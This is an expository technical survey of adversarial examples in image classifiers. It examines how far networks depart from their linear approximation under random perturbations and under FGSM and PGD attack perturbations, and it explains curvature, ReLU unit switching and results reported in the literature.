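# How far trained neural networks depart from linearity under random and adversarial perturbations

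## Adversarial examples and the linear explanation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually, an attacker adds a faint pattern to the pixels of a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network now mislabels it, for example as an ostrich. Researchers have known since 2013 that ordinary image classifiers have this weakness, but they still disagree about the cause. One influential explanation is that the networks behave too much like linear functions. Researchers can test this by taking the best linear approximation of the network at the original image and measuring how well it describes the network at the altered one. The result depends on whether the alteration is random or computed by an attacker, and on how the network was trained.

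### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, each scaled here from 0 to 1. A neural network f turns such a list x into one score per class, called a *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

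The *Jacobian* J(x) is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input number. For a single logit, or for the loss, the table has one row, called the *input gradient*, whose entries give the rate at which the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. If z is a perturbation, a list of small changes to the pixels, then the *linear approximation* of the network f at x + z is f(x) + J(x)z. The *deviation from linearity* is the size of the remainder, f(x+z) − f(x) − J(x)z, which is zero for a linear function however large z is.

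Two measures of the size of z come up repeatedly. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker's *perturbation budget* ε is the largest size allowed in one of these norms. For small colour images, ε is often 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

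### Rare pockets

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by editing the e-mails. A decade later, people were surprised by how little an attacker had to change. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. They found a very small one for every image and every network they tried.

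In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 (the root-mean-square change per pixel) reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers to 0% on its training images. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors in the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

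Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network can classify an image correctly under random noise and still misclassify another image very close to it. They regarded the network's output as a highly non-linear function of its input, and adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They tentatively compared these examples to the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it, and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

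Two of their own results fit poorly with the pocket explanation. First, a linear classifier with no hidden layers failed at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the deeper networks, even though a linear function cannot contain pockets. Second, adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different images. The researchers split the training images in half, trained a network on each half, and enlarged the perturbations made for the first network to a strength of 0.1. These perturbations fooled the second network 43% of the time, against 2.7% for noise of equal strength. It is hard to see why the two networks would have rare pockets in the same places. Serban and colleagues report that Gu and Rigazio later examined the pockets and found them fairly large and continuous.

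### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a linear function of many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples, so the earlier explanation, extreme non-linearity, was unnecessary.

The argument takes a few lines. Let the output be w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by weights w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_d, where d is the number of inputs. A perturbation z shifts the output by w·z, the sum of the terms wᵢzᵢ. If the attacker may change each input by at most ε, each term is largest when zᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. No term gets in the way of another, so the best perturbation is z = ε·sign(w), and it shifts the output by

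ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Now suppose a coin toss decides the sign of each change. Every pixel still moves by ε, so this perturbation is as large as the attacker's in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. But the terms it adds to the output have random signs and mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

A small colour image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the aligned perturbation shifts the output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A random-sign perturbation typically shifts it by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The ratio is √3,072, or roughly 55. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is somewhat lower (about 44 for weights normally distributed around zero). In the equal-weight case, a random-sign perturbation would have to change each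 input by about 1.74, more than the distance from black (0) to white (1), to typically match the aligned perturbation's effect.

A single linear function can therefore be very steady under noise and very fragile under attack, so pockets are not needed to explain the contrast that puzzled people in 2013. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. For a classifier with linear logits, the distance to a wrong answer along a random direction is, with high probability, of the order of √d times the distance along the worst direction. If an attacker can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m), so a random 1% of the dimensions is enough to find a perturbation only about ten times the smallest one. The proof also covers non-linear classifiers if the decision boundary, the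 surface on which two classes tie, is very flat. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, it requires that a ball more than 15,000 times as wide as the distance from the image to the boundary fit against the boundary at every point, on both sides.

With standard initialisation, the aligned shift grows only as √d, where d is the number of inputs, rather than in proportion to d as Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned. Their estimate of the shift, εmd, assumes that the average weight size m stays fixed as d grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that standard initialisation makes the weights shrink as 1/√d. The random shift then stays the same as d grows. In the example above, doubling the number of pixels per edge gives 12,288 inputs and weights of 0.005, and the aligned shift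 rises from 0.96 to 1.93. They proved this scaling for a broad class of networks at initialisation, then checked it after training on images enlarged to up to 256 pixels per edge. The gradients still grew as √d, though less steeply in networks trained to resist attacks.

### From a linear function to a network

The arithmetic so far concerns linear functions, and the *linear explanation* adds the empirical claim that trained networks are linear enough for it to apply to them. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because nearly linear networks are easier to train, which leads designers to choose components such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They noted that designers also carefully tune networks built from curved sigmoid units so that the units operate mostly in the straighter part of their range.

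The claim comes with an attack. Replace the loss near x by its linear approximation, L(x) + g·z, where g is the input gradient of the loss. The problem is now the one already solved, with g in place of w, and the best perturbation is

z = ε·sign(g).

This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which needs one gradient computation and one step. If the loss is linear as far as x + z, it rises by exactly ε‖g‖₁, the largest increase possible within the ℓ∞ budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning gives a perturbation parallel to g and a rise of ε‖g‖₂.

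With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM caused a linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of test images. A maxout network, which is built from piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, on images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing. Goodfellow and colleagues counted these results as evidence for linearity, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The perturbations were large by later standards, and an attack succeeds whenever the loss rises far enough along the chosen direction, whether or not it rises linearly.

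"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" makes a better argument from transfer. If direction is what matters, any large enough perturbation that has a positive dot product with the gradient should work, and adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Networks trained on the same task should also end up with similar weights, and so be vulnerable in the same directions. The paper tested this by giving adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a linear classifier and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points in input space. Where both models in a comparison were wrong, the linear classifier chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The paper conceded that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes. It also plotted the logits along the FGSM direction and found them conspicuously piecewise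 linear.

### Iterated attacks and adversarial training

The success of a single step depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation over that step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) relies on the approximation over shorter distances by taking a small step of size α along the sign of the gradient, recomputing the gradient at the new point, and repeating. If a step leaves the budget, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one, which in the ℓ∞ case means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. On a linear loss, PGD with enough steps ends up where FGSM does, so any advantage it has over FGSM indicates curvature. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out that FGSM is often a poor attack because it relies on the gradient at an image to predict the network's behaviour nearby.

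*Adversarial training* runs either attack at each training step and trains the network on the perturbed images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that causes the largest loss on each example, and the outer problem is to find the weights that minimise the average of these losses over the data. Training on FGSM examples solves the inner problem as if the loss were linear. Training on PGD examples solves it more accurately but takes more computation. The paper's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks in the paper.

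Random and aligned perturbations also have different effects when used for training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The error under FGSM was 86.2% when the noise added +ε or −ε to each pixel at random, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε. Noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so training on it rarely exposes the network to the perturbations that cause errors.

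### How far the approximation has to hold

The linear explanation holds only if the network stays close to its linear approximation all the way to the adversarial example, in the direction the attacker chose and at the full perturbation budget (for example, 8/255 per pixel). A small approximation error near the image is not enough, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance and a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

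Early results suggested that the linear approximation might fail for larger perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image as the perturbation budget grew. Some even had a negative dot product with that gradient, so they would have lowered the loss if it were linear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cautioned that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size. They concluded from their experiments that the first-order term dominates in practice, but those experiments measured vulnerability at 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. Among papers critical of the linear explanation, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) disputed the formal argument, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly on trained networks.

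The remainder f(x+z) − f(x) − J(x)z measures how far the network departs from linearity. It should be computed separately for random and adversarial directions, with z as large as the perturbation budget allows.

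## Where the error of the linear approximation comes from

The linear approximation uses the network's slope at x all the way to x + z, so its error comes from changes in the slope along the way. The slope changes gradually in a network of smooth units, whereas in a ReLU network it stays constant until a unit turns on or off, and then jumps. The loss function is itself curved, so the loss can be nonlinear even when the logits are exactly linear.

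### Smooth networks

Take a smooth network with a single output f, whose input gradient at x is g, and move a distance r from x in a direction u of length 1. Taylor's theorem gives

f(x + ru) = f(x) + r g·u + ½r² uᵀHu + terms of order r³.

Here H is the *Hessian*, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to every pair of inputs. The linear approximation consists of the first two terms, so its leading error is

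½r² uᵀHu.

The factor uᵀHu is the curvature along u, the rate at which the slope in that direction changes. Doubling the distance doubles the first-order change but quadruples this error.

Curvature can vary enormously between directions. A Hessian has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λᵢ that belongs to each is the curvature along it. If u has components c₁, …, c_d along the eigenvectors, the curvature along u is λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d². The squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. For a random direction, drawn uniformly from the sphere, each square is 1/d on average, and the average error is

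½r² (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d = ½r² tr(H)/d,

where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. A direction in the top eigenspace, where the curvature equals the largest eigenvalue λ_max, gives an error of

½r² λ_max.

The second error is d·λ_max/tr(H) times the first. This ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal. If only one eigenvalue is nonzero, the ratio is d, which is 3,072 for a small colour image. By comparison, the first-order effects of an aligned and a random perturbation differ by a factor of only √d, or about 55 for the same image.

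Negative eigenvalues complicate the average because they cancel positive ones in the trace. Suppose ten eigenvalues are 20, ten are −20 and the rest are zero. The average error along random directions is then zero, but the curvature along a single random direction is typically about 0.04 in size (the root mean square), nearly 500 times less than the 20 along a top eigenvector.

The gap between random and worst-case directions therefore depends on how many large eigenvalues a trained network has. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) computed all 3,072 eigenvalues for the loss of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Only a few of the eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, were large. A worst-case bound does not reflect this difference between directions.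 For example, *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) bounds the change in a network's confidence using the gradient norm and λ_max. This bound is the same for every direction, but along most directions the second-order term is far smaller than the bound allows.

### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, the error arises at the borders between linear regions, which are sets of inputs for which the same units are active. The linear approximation is exact as long as x + z lies in the same region as x, as Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. The Hessian formula would give an error of zero, because the second derivatives of the logits are zero wherever they exist.

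For a network with one hidden layer, the error beyond the border has an exact formula. Write the output as

f(x) = v₁max(a₁, 0) + … + vₙmax(aₙ, 0) + c,

where aᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ is the *pre-activation* of unit i, the number that the ReLU receives, and vᵢ is the unit's output weight. The perturbation z changes aᵢ by sᵢ = wᵢ·z. In the linear approximation, a unit that is on at x passes on the whole of sᵢ, and a unit that is off passes on nothing. Four cases are possible:

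| Unit at x → at x + z | True change in max(a, 0) | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| on → on | s | s | 0 |
| off → off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on → off | −a | s | −(a + s) |
| off → on | a + s | 0 | a + s |

In the third case a + s is negative and in the fourth it is positive, so the error is |a + s| in both. Multiplying by the output weights and adding up gives

f(x+z) − f(x) − J(x)z = sum of vᵢ|aᵢ + sᵢ| over the units that switch.

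The quantity |aᵢ + sᵢ| is how far a unit has moved past its threshold. A unit that has only just switched adds almost no error, and errors from units with output weights of opposite sign can cancel.

Suppose three units have pre-activations a = (0.3, −0.2, 1.0) and the perturbation changes them by s = (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The new values are (−0.2, −0.1, 1.4), so only the first unit switches, and the error is 0.2v₁. If all the output weights are 1 and c is zero, the output rises from 1.3 to 1.4. The linear approximation predicts a fall to 1.2, because it subtracts 0.5 from the first unit's output, which can fall by only 0.3 before it reaches zero. The approximation is exact up to 60% of the perturbation's strength, where the first unit reaches zero. Beyond that point, the error grows at a constant rate until the second unit switches at twice the original strength, and then it grows faster.

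The direction of z affects the error through s. A random perturbation of length r typically changes a pre-activation by r‖wᵢ‖/√d, while one parallel to wᵢ changes it by r‖wᵢ‖. With ‖wᵢ‖ = 1, r = 0.5 and d = 3,072 inputs, the random perturbation changes the pre-activation by about 0.009 and the parallel one changes it by 0.5. Random noise of this length therefore mostly switches units that were already within about 0.01 of their threshold.

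Some networks have many such units. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a network on FGSM examples. The network had a single convolutional layer with four filters, and one of these filters became an edge detector, which amplifies fine-grained noise. Most of that filter's units were off on a clean image, but weak uniform noise turned nearly half of them on.

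### From switching units to curvature

With many units, the switching formula starts to resemble the smooth one. Suppose the pre-activations near zero are spread evenly with density ρ, independently of the changes s. A unit then switches with probability ρ|sᵢ| and overshoots by |sᵢ|/2 on average when it does. Multiplying these by vᵢ gives its expected contribution to the error, ½ρvᵢsᵢ², which is quadratic in the distance, like ½r²uᵀHu.

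The Hessian of a smooth network with one hidden layer has the same structure. For an activation function σ, the curvature term zᵀHz is the sum of vᵢσ″(aᵢ)sᵢ², so it depends directly on the second derivative of the activation, as *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out. For ReLU, the density of units near their threshold takes the place of σ″. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(βa))/β, lies between the two cases. Its slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over a band that narrows as β increases, and softplus approaches ReLU.

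A ReLU network can therefore behave like a curved function over distances long enough for many units to switch, even though it has no curvature at any point inside a region. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the product Hz from the gradient at two points a finite distance h apart instead of taking derivatives at a point. Their estimate is (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x))/h, where L is the loss. The eigenvalues they report depend on h, which has to be comparable to the size of the perturbations under study.

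### How layers compound the error

In a deeper network, each layer receives the errors of the layers before it and adds its own. Let eₗ be the error in the outputs of layer l, that is, the true change minus the change that the linear approximation predicts. Let kₗ be the list of overshoots |a + s| in that layer, with a zero for every unit that has not switched. The reasoning in the table then gives

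eₗ = ΦₗWₗeₗ₋₁ + kₗ,

where Wₗ is the layer's weight matrix and Φₗ sets the units that were off at x to zero. An error that arises early passes through all the later weights, which can stretch it. It also changes the later pre-activations and so can switch units that would otherwise have stayed as they were.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, derived a related result for smooth networks. They define a function's *normalised curvature* as the norm of its Hessian (the largest eigenvalue in absolute value) divided by the sum of its gradient norm and a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a chain of one-dimensional functions, the total normalised curvature is at most the sum of the layers' normalised curvatures, each multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. If ten layers each have a slope of 1.5, the last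 layer's curvature is multiplied by 1.5⁹, or about 38, because the perturbation is 38 times larger by the time it gets there. Their version for real networks uses the norms of the layers' Jacobians instead of slopes and includes each layer's width as a factor, which can make the bound loose. Linear layers have no curvature, but they can raise the total by amplifying the perturbation before it reaches the next non-linear layer.

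### The curvature of the loss

Attacks usually work on the loss, which applies a softmax and a logarithm to the logits. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin m, the correct logit minus the wrong one, and equals log(1 + e^(−m)). If p is the probability of the correct class, the loss has slope −(1 − p) and second derivative p(1 − p) with respect to m. Both approach zero as the network becomes certain of the correct class, which is called *saturation*.

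If a network assigns probability 0.999 to an image's correct class, its margin is about 6.9. Suppose a perturbation lowers the margin by 10, and the margin changes exactly linearly along the way. The linear approximation of the loss predicts a rise of 0.01, but the true rise is about 3.14, and the network now misclassifies the image. Because the margin is linear here, all of this error comes from the loss function rather than the network's logits.

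Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, worked out the general case for networks with piecewise-linear units. Inside a linear region, the Hessian of the loss is

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where p is now the list of class probabilities and the columns of W are the input gradients of the logits. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so inside a region the linear approximation never overestimates the loss. It also has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are classes, which is ten of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The softmax may therefore be part of the reason why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found so few large ones.

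Singla and colleagues also proved that if the network is nearly certain and the number of classes is large, the Hessian H has only one significant eigenvalue, with an eigenvector almost parallel to the gradient. With two classes, this holds at any level of confidence, because the loss changes only along the gradient of the margin. Singla and colleagues concluded that for confident predictions the Hessian hardly alters saliency maps, which show which pixels matter most for a prediction. Their result concerns the direction of the most effective perturbation, and the first-order estimate of the loss can still be inaccurate, as the example with the margin of 6.9 shows.

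### Why attacks tend to find curved directions

The loss gradient often points in a direction where the loss curves strongly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector, the direction of largest curvature, at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The cosine averaged 0.43 for the standard network and 0.90 after a short period of adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors in the same space. A gradient with a cosine of 0.43 has 18% of its squared length along the top eigenvector, while a random direction has 0.03% on average (1/3,072). Even a single gradient step therefore encounters much of the largest curvature.

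Iterating strengthens the effect, as Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, show for an attack that repeatedly adds α times the current gradient. In the quadratic approximation, the gradient at x + z is g + Hz, so each step multiplies the gradient's component along the i-th eigenvector by 1 + αλᵢ. If γᵢ is that component at the start, then after m steps the perturbation has the component

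γᵢ((1 + αλᵢ)ᵐ − 1)/λᵢ.

Where the eigenvalue is zero, this becomes αmγᵢ, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Take α = 0.01 and two directions with equal gradient components, one with eigenvalue 20 and one with eigenvalue 0. The perturbation is 2.6 times as large in the curved direction as in the flat one after 10 steps, and 9.3 times as large after 20. The attack therefore stays nearly parallel to the gradient when it is weak and turns towards the top eigenvector as it gets stronger. Negative curvature slows the growth of a component, so the perturbation grows faster in directions where the loss curves upwards and the linear approximation underestimates the loss.

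The derivation ignores the perturbation budget and accounts only roughly for PGD's normalised steps, by rescaling the final perturbation. It also assumes that hardly any ReLU units switch, so it can describe only the curvature of the loss. Cheng and colleagues report that the predicted perturbations fitted real ones well on sixteen ReLU networks, but the theory does not explain why an attack would turn towards directions in which many units switch.

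A simpler argument also covers that case. The true rise in the loss is the first-order change plus the remainder. An attack that maximises the rise will produce a perturbation with a somewhat smaller first-order change if a large positive remainder more than makes up for it, whatever the remainder's source. Random noise is not selected in this way. Roth and colleagues therefore used adversarial perturbations as a stand-in for the direction in which the approximation is worst. This is reasonable but imperfect, since an attack maximises the sum rather than the remainder alone.

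### Absolute and relative error

The *absolute error* is the size of the remainder, and the *relative error* is that size divided by the first-order change. An absolute error of 0.01 is negligible if the output changes by 1 but serious if the output changes by 0.01. Random and adversarial directions can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

In an invented example, an image has 3,072 inputs, the gradient has norm 2, and the perturbation has length r = 0.5. The Hessian has k eigenvalues of 20 and the rest are zero, and the gradient lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 20. The adversarial perturbation follows the gradient, so its first-order change is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The linear approximation's error is then ½ × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. A random perturbation typically has a first-order change of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, and an average error of 2.5 × k/3,072.

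| | Adversarial, any k | Random, k = 10 | Random, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order change | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Absolute error | 2.5 | 0.008 | 0.081 |
| Relative error | 2.5 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

With ten curved directions (k = 10), the adversarial perturbation has the larger absolute and relative error. With a hundred, its absolute error is still about 31 times that of the random perturbation, but its relative error is smaller. Going from the adversarial to the random direction multiplies the error by k/d and the first-order change by 1/√d, so the relative error is multiplied by k/√d. The random perturbation therefore has the larger relative error when k exceeds √d, which is about 55.

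For random directions, the relative error is the average error divided by the typical first-order change. Averaging the ratios for individual directions would not work, because some directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient. Their first-order change is close to zero, so their very large ratios would dominate the average.

Absolute error also depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying all the logits by 0.1 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the absolute error in the logits by ten. Scale therefore matters when comparing standard and robust networks. Srinivas and colleagues note that robust networks have small gradients, which tends to make their Hessians small too, and ask whether such networks are really more linear. Normalised curvature removes the effect of scale by dividing the curvature by the gradient norm. It is 10 in the example above, and multiplying it by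 r/2 gives 2.5, the relative error of the adversarial perturbation. But the gradient norm gives the first-order change along the gradient, which is √d times larger than the typical change along a random direction, so normalised curvature cannot reveal a reversal like the one at k = 100.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

Random and adversarial perturbations should be compared at the same ℓ2 length, not just the same ℓ∞ budget, because the second-order error grows with the square of the ℓ2 length. At ε = 8/255, an FGSM perturbation of a small colour image has length 1.74, as does noise that moves every pixel by exactly ε up or down. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has a typical length of only 1.00, which by itself cuts the expected error to a third. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can also differ in ℓ2 length. A popular variant of FGSM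 starts from a random point within the budget, and with the recommended step size its perturbations are about as long as those of plain FGSM at 7/255. They attribute the variant's advantage in training to this shorter length, and found that the approximation error of ReLU networks, too, depends strongly on ℓ2 length at a fixed ℓ∞ size.

Anyone making the comparison also has to state which output they measured. Roth and colleagues measured the deviation from linearity in the features of the last hidden layer, as a Euclidean norm. Errors in different features can cancel in a logit but not in this norm. If two units each overshoot by 0.2 and have output weights of 1 and −1, the error is 0.28 in the features and zero in the logit. The loss can also saturate, so a network that is very confident on clean images can have a nearly flat loss under noise and a sharply curved one under attack, even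 if its logits are equally linear in both directions. Measuring the logits or the margin avoids this, but the loss is the relevant output for explaining how FGSM or PGD behaves. In that case, the networks being compared should be similarly confident.

Finally, "the adversarial direction" can mean the gradient at x, its sign, or the end point of an iterated attack. The sign points in a different direction from the gradient, with a cosine of about 0.8 between the two if the gradient's entries are normally distributed. The end point depends on the network's behavior along the attack's path, including the remainder that the attack exploits, and it changes with the budget. Shrinking a PGD perturbation made for 8/255 to a quarter of its size does not in general give the one that PGD would find at 2/255. A curve of error against distance therefore also depends on whether one perturbation was rescaled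 or the attack was run again at each distance.

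## How well the linear approximation predicts the output

To test the linear approximation, researchers compute it at an image, perturb the image and compare the predicted output with the true one. Most early experiments found networks close to linear, but they used only weak perturbations or tests that can miss a change of slope near the image. Roth et al. and Andriushchenko and Flammarion later measured the approximation's error directly, along random and adversarial directions, up to the full perturbation budget. They found that robust networks stay much closer to linear than standard ones, and that the error in the loss is much larger for an FGSM perturbation than for a random one of the same length.

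All the networks in these experiments are convolutional or fully connected, and the most direct measurements come from fairly small networks and 32-by-32 images. The results may not carry over to vision transformers, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input together and their activations are usually smooth.

### Logits along the direction of an attack

The earliest evidence is a plot by Goodfellow and colleagues. They took a maxout network trained on clean MNIST digits, moved one image of a 4 back and forth along its FGSM direction, and plotted all ten logits against ε. The curves were piecewise linear, and the wrong classifications were stable over a wide, continuous range of ε. For this image at least, the plot is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets.

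A mostly straight plot of the logits is weaker evidence for the linear approximation than it may seem. The logits of a maxout network are piecewise linear along any straight line, whatever the network has learned, so the accuracy of the approximation depends on where the pieces join. Suppose a logit rises with slope 1 from ε = 0 to ε = 0.05 and with slope 10 from there to ε = 0.25. Most of its plot would look straight, but the logit rises by 2.05 in total, while the slope at the image predicts a rise of 0.25.

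In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested linearity on three larger convolutional networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. All three were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct class out of the network's five highest scores. They then strengthened the perturbation and tracked the correct class's score before the softmax.

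The first test was whether f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z) for an image x and a perturbation z, as for a linear function. The equation failed badly, and f(z), the network's response to the perturbation alone, was unrelated to the change that the perturbation caused in the image's score. This result has little bearing on the linear approximation at x, because a perturbation without an image is far from x. The equation would also fail for an exactly linear score with a constant term b, because f(x) + f(z) contains b twice and f(x + z) contains it once.

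Luo and colleagues also ran a more relevant, local test. They drew a straight line from the score at x to the score at x + 2z and measured how far the score at x + z was from this line. The errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those from assuming f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z). They concluded that the networks are linear near an image, at least for changes to the part that shows an object the network recognises. For stronger perturbations, the score no longer changed at the same rate. They attributed this to ReLUs, since a stronger perturbation leaves more units at zero.

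However, a line through two outputs can differ a lot from the line given by the gradient. Suppose the slope along z changes once, by an amount Δ, a tenth of the way from x to x + z. The linear approximation at x then misses the score at x + z by 0.9Δ, while the line from x to x + 2z misses it by only 0.05Δ. The test therefore barely detects slope changes close to the image, which cause the largest errors in the linear approximation.

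The distances in this experiment varied because z was the smallest perturbation that fooled the network for each image. Judging by eye, Luo and colleagues estimated that perturbations became slightly visible at an average change of about 15 brightness levels per pixel, or 6% of the range. At that strength, the three networks were only 10% to 20% accurate, so z was weaker than that for most images.

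Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested the gradient by using it to predict where the network's answer would change. The Jacobian at x gives the rate at which the gap between the highest logit and another class's logit closes as the image moves along the attack direction. Dividing the gap by this rate gives the distance at which the two classes should tie. For example, a gap of 6 and a rate of 4 per unit of length give a distance of 1.5. The smallest such distance over all classes is the predicted distance to a wrong answer.

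For every MNIST test image, the linear approximation was used to predict how far the image could move along the loss gradient before the network changed its answer, and this prediction was compared with the actual distance. The shorter the actual distance, the more tightly the predictions clustered around it. This test is useful because it measures errors in the difference between two logits, which decides the classification. But the good agreement was for images already close to a decision boundary, and any network of this kind is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

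Cubuk and colleagues also found indirect evidence of linearity in larger networks. If the logits respond linearly to an attack, an attack of strength ε succeeds on every image whose gap is smaller than some multiple of ε. If small gaps of every size are also about equally common, the loss of accuracy should be proportional to ε. Under FGSM, the loss in a range of ImageNet networks grew as a power of ε, with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.1, for ε below 0.2 of a brightness level. In a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the exponent was 0.99 for ε up to one full level.

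Both ranges are far short of the usual eight levels, and the loss of accuracy flattened out under stronger attacks. The exponent also depends on how common small gaps are, so a value near 1 supports the two assumptions together but cannot establish linearity by itself.

### Gradient size and attack damage

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises a linear loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient, so networks with larger gradients should be more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training many copies of a network with six convolutional layers and one linear layer, varying the method and strength of protection. They attacked the copies with perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, which have an ℓ2 length of about 0.28.

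The share of images that an attack could push into another class depended almost entirely on the network's average gradient norm, regardless of how the network had been trained. Ten of the networks were also tested with FGSM, ℓ2 attacks and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image to the nearest decision boundary of the linearised network. Vulnerability varied considerably between attacks, but under each it rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

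Training experiments also support the linear approximation. If the loss is linear, its average over a clean image and its perturbed copy is L + ½ε‖g‖₁, so training on both should have the same effect as penalizing the gradient norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks both ways, and the curves of gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy against ε nearly coincided.

A close relationship between gradient norm and vulnerability does not show whether the first-order approximation correctly predicts how much the loss rises. If the true rise were twice the predicted rise in every network, the relationship would be just as close.

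Another measurement by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues does test the size, and it gives roughly that factor of two. Dividing the rise in the loss between x and x + z by ε gives the average slope along the way, which can be compared directly with the gradient norm at x. They made this comparison on CIFAR-10 test images enlarged to 256 pixels per edge. The gradient norms at the original images were on average half as large as those in their surroundings, so the remainder was about as large as the first-order change. They suggested that this might explain why training on iterated attacks works better than training on single-step ones.

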